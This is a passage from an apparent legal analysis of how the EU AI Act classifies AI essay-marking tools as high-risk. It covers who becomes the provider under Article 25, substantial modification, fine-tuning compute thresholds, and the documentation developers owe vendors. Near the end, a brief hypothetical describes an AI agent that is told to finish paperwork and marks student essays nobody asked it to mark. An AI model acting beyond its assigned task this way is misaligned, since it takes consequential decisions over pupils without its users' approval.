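The high-risk category could also expand from marks to comments. According to CADE, the digital rights organisation CDT Europe wants the Commission to treat formative assessment as high-risk too, because it can significantly influence what students learn. If the Commission agreed, the planning assistant's comments on drafts would become a listed use. The company would then have to comply with the high-risk requirements or drop the comments, which would leave an education edition that mostly helps with lesson plans.

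### The case for a strict reading

Under the Act, the provider first classifies its own system, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities. If a single clause in the terms of service were enough to avoid the high-risk rules, a company could forbid marking in its contract while advertising it on its website. The rules would then apply only to companies that left out the clause. A rule that the documents must agree with one another prevents this and adds little work for an honest company.

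The same reasoning gives some support to the rule on silence. A company that tells schools its assistant can help with every part of a teacher's job is inviting teachers to mark with it, since marking is a large part of the job. It would be odd if that company had fewer duties than a small vendor that advertised a marking tool built on the same model.

No organisation seems to have published a defence of paragraph 12, and the Commission gives no reasons for it in the paragraph. According to CADE's summary, CDT Europe accepts that general-purpose models may become high-risk in deployment even if the original provider did not intend this. But it asks for a clearer rule on when deployers take over the provider's responsibilities. This differs from holding the assistant's original provider responsible, so it is not quite a defence of paragraph 12.

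### The objections

The main criticism is that paragraph 12 replaces the Act's test with a different one. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), submitted on 15 July, BSA argues that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate the GPAI [general-purpose AI] system category". BSA goes further in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), published in September, arguing that no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use, so the draft turns a test of intended purpose into a test of capability.

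That overstates what the Commission wrote. The planning assistant is capable of marking but isn't classified as high-risk, because its provider has described its limits consistently. But BSA has a point about assistants whose providers haven't described their limits. Two such assistants could be classified differently if one uses a capable model and the other uses a model too weak to mark an essay.

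In September, BSA proposes that the Commission delete the sentence about uses that are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", but this would not achieve much. The sentence before it contains the rule that a broad presentation without limits includes high-risk uses. The deletion would leave that rule in place and remove the words that direct attention to realistic uses.

In July, BSA also asked that a system not count as high-risk if its provider presents it as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. This goes too far in the other direction, because almost every developer of a chat assistant could truthfully say that it did not design the assistant specifically for grading, without telling users not to grade with it.

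The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (2026), in its statement on the draft, makes a narrower and better argument. The Act uses foreseeability to describe misuse, which falls outside the intended purpose, but the Commission uses it in paragraph 12 to help decide what the intended purpose is, so the two become hard to tell apart. The Commission could reply that foreseeability matters only where the provider has left the use open, and that a predictable use remains misuse if the provider has consistently excluded it. That reply works for the planning assistant but is weaker for the silent provider, because the Act defines intended purpose as a use "as specified" in the provider's material, and a company that promises help with "any task" has arguably not specified marking.

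The Commission's position on contradictory exclusions is therefore easier to defend than its position on silence. A court could easily accept that advertising outweighs a clause in the terms, since the Act lists advertising as evidence. To accept the rule on silence, it would have to read a general promise as specifying every use it could cover. BSA also objects that a change this large does not belong in guidance. A provider could challenge the rule in court, but most schools and small vendors would probably follow it long before a judgment.

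Article 25 of the Act gives the critics some support. It covers anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The legislators evidently expected some general-purpose systems to start outside the high-risk category. Paragraph 12 leaves room for this, but mainly for systems whose providers have written careful exclusions. DLA Piper sets out the rival view that the user determines the specific use of a multi-purpose assistant and so defines its intended purpose. That view is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which ties the intended purpose to the provider. It better describes when a user becomes the provider.

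### What the rule would mean for schools

The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), calls paragraph 12 "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules and warns that it could affect chatbot users as well as suppliers. Suppose a school buys a broadly advertised assistant and uses it only for letters to parents and lesson plans. If the assistant is high-risk because its provider did not exclude any uses, the school is using a high-risk system, even though it never uses the assistant to mark, place or select anyone. Read literally, the deployer's duties would apply even to the letters. A sensible authority would be unlikely to prioritise this, but the school would depend on the authority's discretion.

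Providers can prevent this by excluding every listed use. Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies concerned that allowing customers' high-risk uses might make their systems high-risk by default, according to an undated note from LexisNexis, a legal publisher. Providers also have a strong commercial reason to exclude these uses, because a provider that accepted them all would have to meet the high-risk requirements for purposes as different as grading essays and assessing creditworthiness.

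Such exclusions might not change what teachers do. Most US public school teachers in the Gallup study had no guidance on grading with AI, and European teachers are unlikely to read a supplier's terms of service unprompted. A teacher who has never seen the exclusion will keep using the assistant for marking. The provider will have no duty under the high-risk rules to test the assistant for that use, and the school may itself become the provider by changing the intended purpose. An express exclusion can also affect which documents the company must hand over.

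This is a serious objection to relying on exclusions, but it also applies to the industry's alternative. If silence or a disclaimer were enough, the same teacher would mark with the same untested assistant, with even less warning. A better rule would require the assistant to display the limitation during use, for example in a notice when someone asks for a final mark. The Commission could introduce this without changing the Act, by listing such a notice as an example of a "concrete" limitation.

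### What the final text could settle

Business associations disagree about how much of paragraph 12 to keep, but they agree that companies need to know what an adequate exclusion looks like. The German Chamber asks for sample wording, a simple self-assessment template and a checklist of the minimum information that defines an intended purpose. BSA wants examples of contracts and product documents that limit high-risk uses "consistently". A few examples from education would be especially useful, because a single sentence often makes the difference between feedback and marking.

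ACT | The App Association's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), submitted on 23 June on behalf of small developers, is milder than BSA's. The association accepts paragraph 12 and asks the Commission to confirm that clear and coherent limits will count. It is particularly concerned about narrow products built on a general-purpose model, such as an app that only writes vocabulary quizzes. The draft already seems to protect such an app, and the Commission could confirm this in one sentence. Paragraph 12 concerns systems that their providers present as broadly applicable, and a quiz app does not become one just because its model could also grade a dissertation.

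The day after the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups feared the draft would put general-purpose AI in the high-risk category. The final guidelines apparently haven't been published yet, and there is no sign that the Commission has changed paragraph 12. For now, a company can advertise its assistant for grading without taking on any high-risk duties.

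Companies that wait to advertise a high-risk use may have trouble claiming the grace period for systems already on the market before 2 December 2027. The German Chamber warns that uncertainty about intended purpose may also affect this grace period. If the planning assistant goes on sale in 2026 with marking excluded, and its provider starts to advertise marking in 2028 without altering the software, the provider could argue that the grace period still applies because the design has not changed. But the grace period is for high-risk systems that were already on the market, and an assistant that excluded every high-risk use was arguably not one of them. A competitor that had advertised marking from the start would have a stronger claim.

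## How a vendor or school becomes the provider

The provider must meet most of the high-risk requirements, including testing, documentation, conformity assessment and registration. The provider is usually the company that made the product. But if a company rules out marking as a use of its chat assistant and a school marks with it anyway, the company has no duty to show that the assistant marks well, and Article 25 of the AI Act may make the school the provider. The high-risk rules don't apply until 2 December 2027.

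### The ordinary route and Article 25

A vendor that builds a marking tool and sells it under its own name is the tool's provider, even if another company trained the model. This follows from the Act's general definition of a provider, which *Article 25* also uses. The definition includes individuals and public authorities, so an education ministry that pays a software company to build a placement system and runs it under the ministry's name is the provider.

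Article 25(1) extends the role to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties. In the European Commission's summary, they may take on the provider's duties if they do any of the following:

- put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- make a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk;
- change the intended purpose of a system not classified as high-risk, including a general-purpose AI system, so that it becomes high-risk.

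The earlier provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, though it will often have to help its successor.

A change of purpose may require no technical work. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the decision to use a general-purpose system in a high-risk area is what matters legally, whether or not the software is altered. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. It is the most detailed published analysis of these rules that covers a university's use of AI.

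### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system, after it has gone on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. The size of a change therefore does not determine whether it is a substantial modification.

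The Act treats a substantially modified system as a new one, which needs a new conformity assessment. But as Schnurr notes, the concept of substantial modification comes from EU product safety law, and the Commission's handbook on that law, the Blue Guide, does not require anyone to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. When a system keeps learning after sale, the Act does not count changes in its performance as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

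Suppose a vendor has assessed its tool for marking English essays by pupils aged 14 to 16, and a school then uses it to decide which ability group each new pupil joins. Schnurr would assume that this shift from one listed use to another is substantial, so the school would become the provider of the modified system. If the school instead uses the tool to mark history essays or the work of 11-year-olds, the listed use stays the same. Schnurr considers it unsettled when such extensions become substantial, and asks the Commission to clarify the threshold.

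Schnurr also discusses several changes to a recruitment system that have close equivalents in marking. Retraining the tool each year on recent essays could shift marks between groups of pupils. A school could use the vendor's settings page to give spelling more weight, which might change who passes even though the code and training data stay the same. The vendor could also replace the underlying model with a newer version that marks differently. Schnurr does not classify these changes as substantial or routine, because that depends on what the vendor anticipated in its assessment.

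Who makes the change matters as much as how large it is. A vendor that replaces the model remains the provider and may have to repeat its assessment, while the school remains the deployer. The test for a substantial modification probably also decides when an older product loses its grace period, since under recital 177 of the Act a "significant change" in design is equivalent in substance to such a modification.

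Vendors can influence how much of this risk falls on schools. A vendor that assesses its tool for all written subjects and any marking scheme leaves schools free to adapt it. A narrow assessment is cheaper, but a school that goes beyond it may become a provider without realising. Before buying a tool, a school should ask the vendor to state in writing which changes the assessment covers.

### Who is the provider in practice

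The table assumes that the marks count towards a grade and that the high-risk rules already apply. The last three rows also assume that the company behind the chat assistant has properly excluded marking, so the assistant is not high-risk to begin with.

| Case | Provider of the marking system | Deployer | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor sells a tool built through a developer's interface | Vendor | School | High |
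| School authority puts its own name on that tool | School authority, subject to contract | The schools that use it | Fairly high |
| University builds its own grader on a model | University | University | High |
| School configures a custom assistant with a rubric | Probably the school | School | Moderate |
| Teacher pastes essays into a chat assistant, following school policy | Probably the school | School | Low to moderate |
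| Teacher does the same against school policy | Probably nobody | School or teacher | Low |

#### The vendor's tool

In Schnurr's recruiting example, a company accesses a general-purpose system through an API, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the purpose of the general-purpose one. The same applies to the essay tool, where the company sends essays and a marking scheme and gets back marks.

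A vendor that calls a model directly, with no finished assistant in between, also becomes the provider, because it has developed a new AI system rather than changed the purpose of an existing one. This distinction does not matter to the school, but it can affect what help the vendor can demand from the developer.

#### The school authority's label

Suppose a regional authority licenses the essay tool for its 200 schools, replaces the vendor's logo with its own and calls the product the region's marking service. The authority becomes the provider because it has put its name on a high-risk system that was already on the market. This applies even though it changed nothing else and has no engineers.

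The European Commission notes that the rule on rebranding does not override contracts that allocate the obligations differently, so an authority that puts its own name on a vendor's system can agree with the vendor that the vendor will keep them. This exception covers only rebranding, so a school that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose cannot rely on it. It is unclear what happens if the vendor accepts the obligations and then neglects them. A careful authority would avoid this question by keeping the vendor's name on the product.

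If the vendor builds a tool specially for the authority, and nobody sold it before it enters service under the authority's name, the authority is the provider under the general definition because it had the system developed. The authority then cannot rely on the contractual exception in Article 25. To the teachers who use the tool, this arrangement may look identical to one in which the vendor was already selling it.

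#### The university's own grader

A university that writes its own grading software on top of a model and uses it on its own students is both provider and deployer. It is a provider even if it sells nothing, because the Act also covers "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use. Utrecht University's *High-risk AI*, a page of guidance for its staff, says that both sets of duties apply even if the tool never leaves the university. Utrecht expects to be only a deployer in most cases, because it buys ready-made tools.

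The main doubt is about research. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a computer science department can build a grader and test it on old, anonymous scripts for a paper. The exemption ends when the grader starts producing real marks. Utrecht University asks researchers to report a project early if they eventually want to use the tool in teaching and it might be high-risk.

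The general exemption for development work before a product's release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which can include a pilot on current students. Schnurr explains that the Act has separate rules for such tests of high-risk systems, which require a testing plan, registration, oversight by the market surveillance authority and the informed consent of the people involved. A lecturer who tries out the department's grader on this year's exam without telling anyone has met none of these requirements.

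#### The custom assistant with a rubric

Several chat assistants let customers save instructions and documents as a custom assistant. Suppose a school's head of English writes "mark each essay out of 20 using the attached rubric", uploads the rubric, names the result "Essay Marker" and shares it with 12 colleagues. This takes an afternoon and requires no coding, but it is technically close to what the vendor in the first case did, since a vendor's product may also consist largely of standing instructions and a marking scheme.

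The school has probably become a provider, because it has given a general-purpose system a specific purpose on the Act's list, recorded that purpose in the instructions and put the result into regular use. A teacher who keeps a favourite prompt in a text file could reasonably object that a rubric is just input, and that saving a request does not create a new product any more than saving a letter template does. That objection is much weaker once a department has named, shared and adopted the assistant, because by then the school has specified what the assistant is for.

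The school is only a deployer if the company behind the assistant advertises marking by rubric, because the assistant is then already high-risk and the school is using it as its provider intended. Under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, the same could be true if the company failed to exclude marking. A school can therefore have heavier duties when it marks with an assistant whose company forbids marking than with one whose company advertises it. The reason for this difference is that a company that advertises marking must test its assistant for that use.

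Article 25 is also harder to apply when a company says nothing about using its assistant for marking. The article refers to systems that have "not been classified as high-risk", which could mean either that the company did not classify the assistant as high-risk or that the law does not. The second reading is preferable, because under the first a company could misclassify its own product and pass the provider's duties to every school that used it for marking.

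### The teacher with a chat assistant

The hardest case is a teacher who pastes essays into an ordinary chat assistant, because the school has not built, bought or put its name on a tool for this use. Whether anyone becomes the provider again depends on whether they have changed the assistant's intended purpose, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about that.

#### The argument that the school becomes the provider

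Article 25 expressly covers general-purpose AI systems and names deployers among those who can become providers. A deployer of a chat assistant often changes only what the assistant is used for. If only technical changes or new packaging counted, this wording would cover few besides vendors, most of whom would be providers anyway. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) also argues, in general terms, that deploying a general-purpose system in a high-risk domain would "likely qualify" as a change of purpose, which would make the deployer the provider.

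Another, more practical argument is that if neither the company nor the school is the provider, nobody has to check whether the marks are accurate or biased, even though the pupils are in the same position as those at a school that bought a high-risk tool. Schools could then avoid the high-risk rules by letting teachers use consumer software instead of buying a product made for marking.

#### The argument that it is misuse or mere use

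The opposing argument is that a teacher who types a request does not change the intended purpose, because the provider's own material defines that purpose and the request leaves the material unchanged. If that material excludes marking, using the assistant to mark work looks like reasonably foreseeable misuse. If every such use also changed the purpose, there would be no distinction left between purpose and misuse.

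The duties of deployers support the same reading. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, and one that ignores them is normally a deployer in breach. It would be strange if ignoring instructions always made the deployer a provider instead. This suggests that the legislators distinguished between using a product wrongly and turning it into another product. The comparison is not decisive, because the duty applies to systems that are already high-risk, and the chat assistant is not.

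If one teacher uses a general-purpose model to mark 28 essays, the school could have to write technical documentation for a system whose workings it cannot see. Schnurr takes the broader view in the companion paper but is more cautious here. A low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, which would be hard to reconcile with a law meant to keep duties proportionate to risks.

#### Why the school's decision should matter

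The two arguments are easier to reconcile if a change of purpose requires a decision by the school, not just use by an employee. A school that tells staff to mark end-of-term essays with the assistant has set a new purpose, much as a vendor does in its instructions. The same is probably true if it trains staff to mark this way or circulates a standard marking prompt. In each case the school is probably the provider, though no court or authority has confirmed this reading.

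If a teacher misuses a chat assistant by marking with it against school policy, it is hard to claim that the school has given the assistant that purpose. Treating the teacher as the provider would also be unreasonable, even though the definition includes individuals, because a teacher cannot be expected to carry out a conformity assessment. More plausibly, the assistant stays outside the high-risk category and nobody becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The pupil would then have to rely on data protection law and the school's rules on marking and appeals.

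Whether the school or the teacher is the deployer is also debatable. The school could argue that it gave no authority for a use it had banned, but the teacher was doing the school's work, and the school issued the grade. Utrecht University illustrates the exception for personal use with teachers who try out a tool solely for their own private experience. That would cover testing an assistant at home on an invented essay.

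Many schools will have no policy at all, and their position can change without anyone noticing. Teachers may first ask the model for comments, then for a provisional mark, and after a year half the department may be copying its marks into the grade book. Schnurr asks the Commission to address this drift, in which a system comes to serve a high-risk purpose through everyday use by staff, without anyone deciding that it should. If the head teacher knows about the practice and does nothing, it is reasonable to treat that as a decision by the school, because a test that looked only at written policies would give schools a reason not to write any.

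Marking by hand with AI-written material is less worrying. In another of Schnurr's examples, university staff use a general-purpose system to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then use the solutions to grade students' answers themselves. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is close enough to a listed use. The Commission's draft classification guidelines suggest that it is not, because they treat writing questions as preparatory when a teacher then assesses the student. A mistake in a sample solution could still make every student lose a mark, but the system has not judged anyone's work.

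### Who provides a fine-tuned model

A school or vendor that fine-tunes a model may also become the provider of the model, as distinct from the marking system. The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The test for becoming a provider is much clearer for models than for systems. Under the Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 on providers of general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

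As an indication of when this happens, the Commission uses computing power. The modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. Engineers count this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common estimate for the training of a language model is

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens processed

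where a token is a word or part of a word.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose a vendor fine-tunes this model on 5,000 marked essays, each 1,000 tokens long including its mark, and goes through the set three times. The model then processes 15 million tokens, which takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10⁷) = 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one millionth of the original training. The vendor would need about 1.7 billion essays to reach the threshold.

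A school or vendor often cannot find out how much computation the original training took. In that case, the Commission's guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, it is one third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², which is more than 5,000 times the computation used for fine-tuning in the example. For a model with systemic risk, it is a hundred times higher. The threshold is only indicative and the guidelines are not binding, but ordinary fine-tuning on a school's own essays would not come near it.

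Schnurr also describes an exception for people who modify a model purely for internal use, but a school would be unwise to rely on it. Among other conditions, the use must not affect people's rights, and a tool that helps decide grades may well do so. A school's fine-tuning is seldom large enough to need the exception anyway.

If a university fine-tunes a general-purpose model on old exam scripts and builds a grader on it, the university is the provider of the grader, even if the fine-tuning stays below the threshold and the developer remains the provider of the model. Fine-tuning that uses little computation can still affect pupils. For example, fine-tuning on 5,000 essays marked by examiners who were harsh on spelling could lower the marks of pupils with dyslexia. Such fine-tuning could be a substantial modification if the tool was already high-risk and its assessment did not foresee the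 change.

Utrecht University's guidance treats the two issues as one, saying that the university becomes a provider if it fine-tunes an existing tool so that the tool's "purpose/risk" changes. This is a sensible warning for staff, but it is both too broad and too narrow. A system does not become high-risk just because fine-tuning makes it riskier; its purpose must change to a listed one. A school can also change the purpose without fine-tuning, as the custom assistant shows.

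### Proposals for a different division

Most proposals would clarify Article 25 rather than replace it. Schnurr wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, with realistic examples that both engineers and lawyers can use. The lists would follow existing EU guidance on software in medical devices, which combines examples with a decision flowchart. For marking tools, such a list could settle whether a new rubric or a replacement model requires a new assessment.

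Schnurr would generally exempt routine updates from the regime so that it does not discourage providers from improving their products. The Commission could add a periodic check of whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification. This would suit marking tools well, because a vendor might adjust the tool's instructions every month and move the average mark by only a tenth of a point each time. Schnurr acknowledges that the check would add to the compliance burden. A vendor could limit this burden by running the same set of essays through the tool before and after each update and keeping the results.

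The Commission could keep paragraph 12 of its classification draft and still add the clearer rule CDT Europe wants on when responsibility passes to the deployer. But it would have to explain what happens after a company validly excludes marking from the permitted uses of its AI. At present, the company can exclude marking, the school can say it never approved that use, and the teacher can keep using the AI to mark.

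AI agents could make it harder to determine who the provider is. Suppose a teacher tells an agent with access to the school's learning platform to "finish the end-of-term paperwork", and the agent finds six unmarked essays and marks them. Neither the teacher's request nor the supplier's description of the agent mentioned marking. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to systems whose actual purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation in which it acts. A school's simplest safeguard would be to deny the agent permission to enter marks.

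### The promised guidelines

The Commission has been planning guidance on these questions for more than a year. In September, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (2025) reported that the AI Office had told member states it would deal with classification separately from the duties along the value chain. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission announced in December that the AI Office would develop both sets of guidelines in 2026. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification.

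In its classification draft of May 2026, the European Commission repeated that it was preparing guidelines on Article 25, which would explain in more detail when each of the three circumstances may apply. The guidelines do not seem to have appeared, even as a draft. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November reports a new draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, open for comments until 15 January 2027, but mentions no draft on Article 25. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the Commission will probably miss its target. Schools that want to build marking assistants for the 2027 school year may have to choose their designs before they know whether the Commission would treat them as providers.

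## What the model developer must pass on

Before a marking tool can go on sale under the high-risk rules, its provider must document how accurate it is, what risks it carries and what data went into it. A vendor that reaches a model through an API has never seen the training data. A school that became a provider by saving a rubric in a chat assistant knows even less. The AI Act gives them three ways to get information from the companies that supply them:

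- Article 53(1)(b) requires developers to document their models for anyone who builds a system on them.
- Article 25(2) requires the provider of an existing system to help whoever takes over as its provider.
- Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what the suppliers will share.

The documentation duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The other two duties start on 2 December 2027 for educational systems. Until then, a vendor preparing its essay tool has a legal right only to the model documentation and must negotiate for everything else.

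### Documentation for those who build on a model

Under Recital 101 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), vendors need a good understanding of a model both to build it into products and to meet their own legal duties. Developers must therefore keep documentation up to date and make it available to vendors. Annex XII lists the minimum that this documentation must contain.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to help show compliance, contains more practical rules. The relevant part is the *Transparency Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute. Developers that sign promise to publish a contact address and give vendors a standard set of documentation. They also promise to supply any further information a vendor needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days of a request.

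Developers that have not signed the Code of Practice must still comply with Article 53. According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, they must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. But they have not promised to answer within 14 days. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and, as of January 2026, Meta among the companies that have not signed.

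The Code's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item as intended for vendors, national authorities or the AI Office. Vendors receive the model's name and versions, release date, licence, acceptable use policy, and the formats and maximum sizes of its inputs and outputs. They also learn how to connect the model to a product and which uses the developer intends or prohibits. They receive the number of parameters only as a range, such as 50 to 100 billion.

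Most of this information helps a vendor's engineers get the tool running, but little of it helps show that the tool marks well. The form has no field for test results, which is understandable because the same form must also work for the recipe app, and the vendor can ask for more. However, the Code commits developers to providing information and does not mention producing new information, so a developer that has never tested its model on German essays can probably reply that it has no figures.

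Outsiders cannot easily judge how much documentation developers give vendors in practice. The Code only encourages developers to publish it, and vendors must keep what they receive confidential. A school therefore cannot count on seeing the developer's documents and depends on the vendor's instructions. The first official checks may not change this soon. Heaton (2026), in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*, reports that the Commission sent its first information requests to model developers in late August. The requests concerned security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and Heaton mentions no questions about documentation for vendors.

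### Help for a new provider

When someone else takes over as the provider of a system, Article 25(2) obliges the earlier provider to cooperate closely with them. Since the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the article specifies what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
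- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The amendment also allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Article 25(2) and (4). For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

This duty would help the regional authority that puts its own name on a vendor's essay tool, because the authority could ask the vendor for its documentation and the tool's known weaknesses. The vendor cannot use the duty against the model developer, because Article 25(2) applies to the earlier provider of the same AI system, and the vendor has built a new system on a model.

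The duty does not apply if the earlier provider has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exception means that none of Article 25(2) applies, including the rule that the earlier provider stops being the provider. But the rest of the sentence mentions only the obligation to cooperate and hand over documentation, so the legislators very probably meant to remove only that obligation.

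The exception is broader than it needs to be. It reasonably spares a company that forbids marking from having to open its systems to every customer who breaks the terms. But if the company knows that its assistant gives the same essay 11 one day and 14 the next, the exception also frees it from telling the school, which would take almost no effort.

It also gives the company more reason to rule out marking as a use of the assistant. A clear exclusion keeps the assistant out of the high-risk category, and the company does not have to help a school that uses it for marking anyway. This disadvantages schools, because few can test a model on their own.

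Under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, the cooperation duty would rarely apply to chat assistants. A school that uses a broadly advertised assistant to mark students' work could become the provider only if the company had clearly excluded marking, and in that case the company would not have to help the school. The duty would matter mainly for narrower products, such as a lesson planner whose maker never mentioned marking. If the Commission drops its rule on companies that don't mention marking, more assistants will start outside the high-risk category without an exclusion, and the duty will apply to more of them.

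### The written agreement

From December 2027, the vendor and the developer must specify in writing the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the vendor needs to comply fully with the Act. The July amendment added AI models to the supplies listed in Article 25(4), so the duty clearly covers a developer whose model runs inside an essay tool. But Article 25(4) has no list of contents like the new one in Article 25(2).

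Schnurr reads the duty as mandatory, so the parties cannot waive it, although they can decide how to cooperate. The duty binds both parties, so if a large developer offers only standard terms that omit the required provisions, a small vendor that accepts them is arguably in breach as well. Article 25(4) does not oblige a developer to accept a customer, so the vendor's practical remedy is to choose another model. Schnurr expects competition to encourage suppliers to offer suitable agreements but accepts that unequal bargaining power will sometimes prevent this.

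Many vendors have no contract with the developer because they rent the model from a cloud company. The wording of Article 25(4) suggests separate agreements between the vendor, as the high-risk provider, and each supplier. Schnurr considers this unworkable in long supply chains, where a vendor may not know who all the suppliers are. He prefers that information pass along existing contracts, so the vendor would ask the cloud company, which would ask the developer.

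Going through the cloud company is more practical, but Article 25(4) largely does not cover the cloud company's request to the developer. If the contract between them does not cover it either, the vendor's question may not reach the developer. The documentation duty does not depend on a contract, so the vendor can ask the developer directly for the model documentation.

### When the company has ruled out marking

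The school with the custom "Essay Marker" is in the weakest position. If the company behind the assistant has clearly excluded marking, and the school has become the provider by adopting the assistant for marking, Article 25(2) doesn't entitle the school to anything from the company. It is doubtful whether the other two duties make up for this.

The documentation duty benefits providers that "intend to integrate" a model into their AI systems. Heaton tells ordinary businesses that this includes anyone who builds a product or a process on somebody else's model, which is probably too broad. The school configured a finished assistant that already contained a model, so it did not integrate one itself. It could argue that it is now the provider of a system with a model inside, but even if it won, it would receive documentation only of the model, and not of the company's own standing instructions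 and filters, which also affect the marks.

Courts would probably try to avoid applying Article 25(4) here, even though its wording covers anyone who supplies "an AI system" for use in a high-risk system and has no exception for excluded uses. If it applied, the company would owe the school much the same help from which Article 25(2) releases it. Schnurr reaches the same result on different grounds, arguing that the duty should arise only where the supplier has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system.

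| Who needs the information | Model documentation | Help from the earlier provider | Written agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor that builds an essay tool on a model | Yes | No | Yes |
| School authority that rebrands the vendor's tool | Doubtful | Yes, from the vendor | Probably, with the vendor |
| School that marks with a lesson planner whose maker never mentioned marking | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
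| School that marks with an assistant whose maker excluded marking | Doubtful | No | Doubtful |

A school in the last row would have a provider's duties without the means to fulfil them. The school should not adopt the assistant for marks that count unless the company agrees in writing to that use and to sharing information.

### Open models

Article 53(2) exempts a developer from the documentation duty if the model's licence allows free use, modification and distribution, and if the developer has published the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

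Article 25(4) has its own open-source exemption, which covers tools, services, processes and components but not general-purpose models. The developer of an open-source model may therefore be exempt from documenting it for vendors but still need a written agreement with each vendor that uses it for marking, even if it does not know the vendor exists. Schnurr's requirement of a direct contract would solve this problem for the developer but leave the vendor with no right to information from the developer under either article.

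The vendor holds its own copy of the model, so it can run tests as often as it likes, keep complete logs and use the same version for years. It still cannot find out what the developer knew about the training data.

### Trade secrets

Developers can protect trade secrets under Article 53(1)(b), though the wording does not let them refuse every request that involves one. Article 25 extends the protection to paragraphs 2 and 3, even though paragraph 3, on the makers of physical products, involves no exchange of information. The legislators may have meant paragraph 4. The apparent slip should make little difference, because recital 88 also protects suppliers' intellectual property and trade secrets.

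As Schnurr points out, a supplier may regard its source code, parameters and performance figures as sensitive, and the vendor needs the performance figures most. Schnurr suggests matching the method of sharing to the sensitivity of the information. General facts could go on a public website, and test results could go to the vendor under a confidentiality agreement. A regulator or a trusted private body could check the most sensitive material and report the result. For an essay tool, such a body might confirm, without revealing the training data, that the developer has tested for uneven performance across languages. Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this last method, though Schnurr thinks a contract could provide for a private body to do this.

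### What the essay tool's vendor needs

Schnurr proposes what suppliers might share for each of the main high-risk requirements. The table compares what the essay tool's vendor needs with what the Code's form covers.

| Item | Standard documentation for vendors | What the vendor must request or negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Intended or prohibited uses | Known risks, countermeasures and tests |
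| Training data | Type, broad source and cleaning methods | Languages, regions and steps against bias |
| Accuracy by language and group | Nothing | Existing results, if any |
| Model changes | Updated documentation | Advance notice and continued access |
| Logs | Nothing | The developer's own records |
| Incidents | Nothing | Warnings of faults found elsewhere |

The vendor's risk assessment has to cover the model as well as the vendor's own software. The vendor learns from the form whether the developer prohibits certain uses, and perhaps which kinds of product should not contain the model. A line such as "not for decision support" would be a reason to choose another model. The vendor must ask separately which risks the developer has found and how it tested for them. This should be one of the easier requests for developers to meet, because they can give many customers the same answer.

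The form is least helpful to vendors on training data. They learn whether the data is text or images, which broad types of source it came from, such as web crawling or user data, and in general terms how the developer cleaned it. Only the authorities learn which languages and regions the data covers, how the developer selected it, and any measures taken against bias. A vendor that sells to schools in Slovenia would want to know how much Slovene the training data contains. The developer must also publish a summary of its training content, which may provide some of this information.

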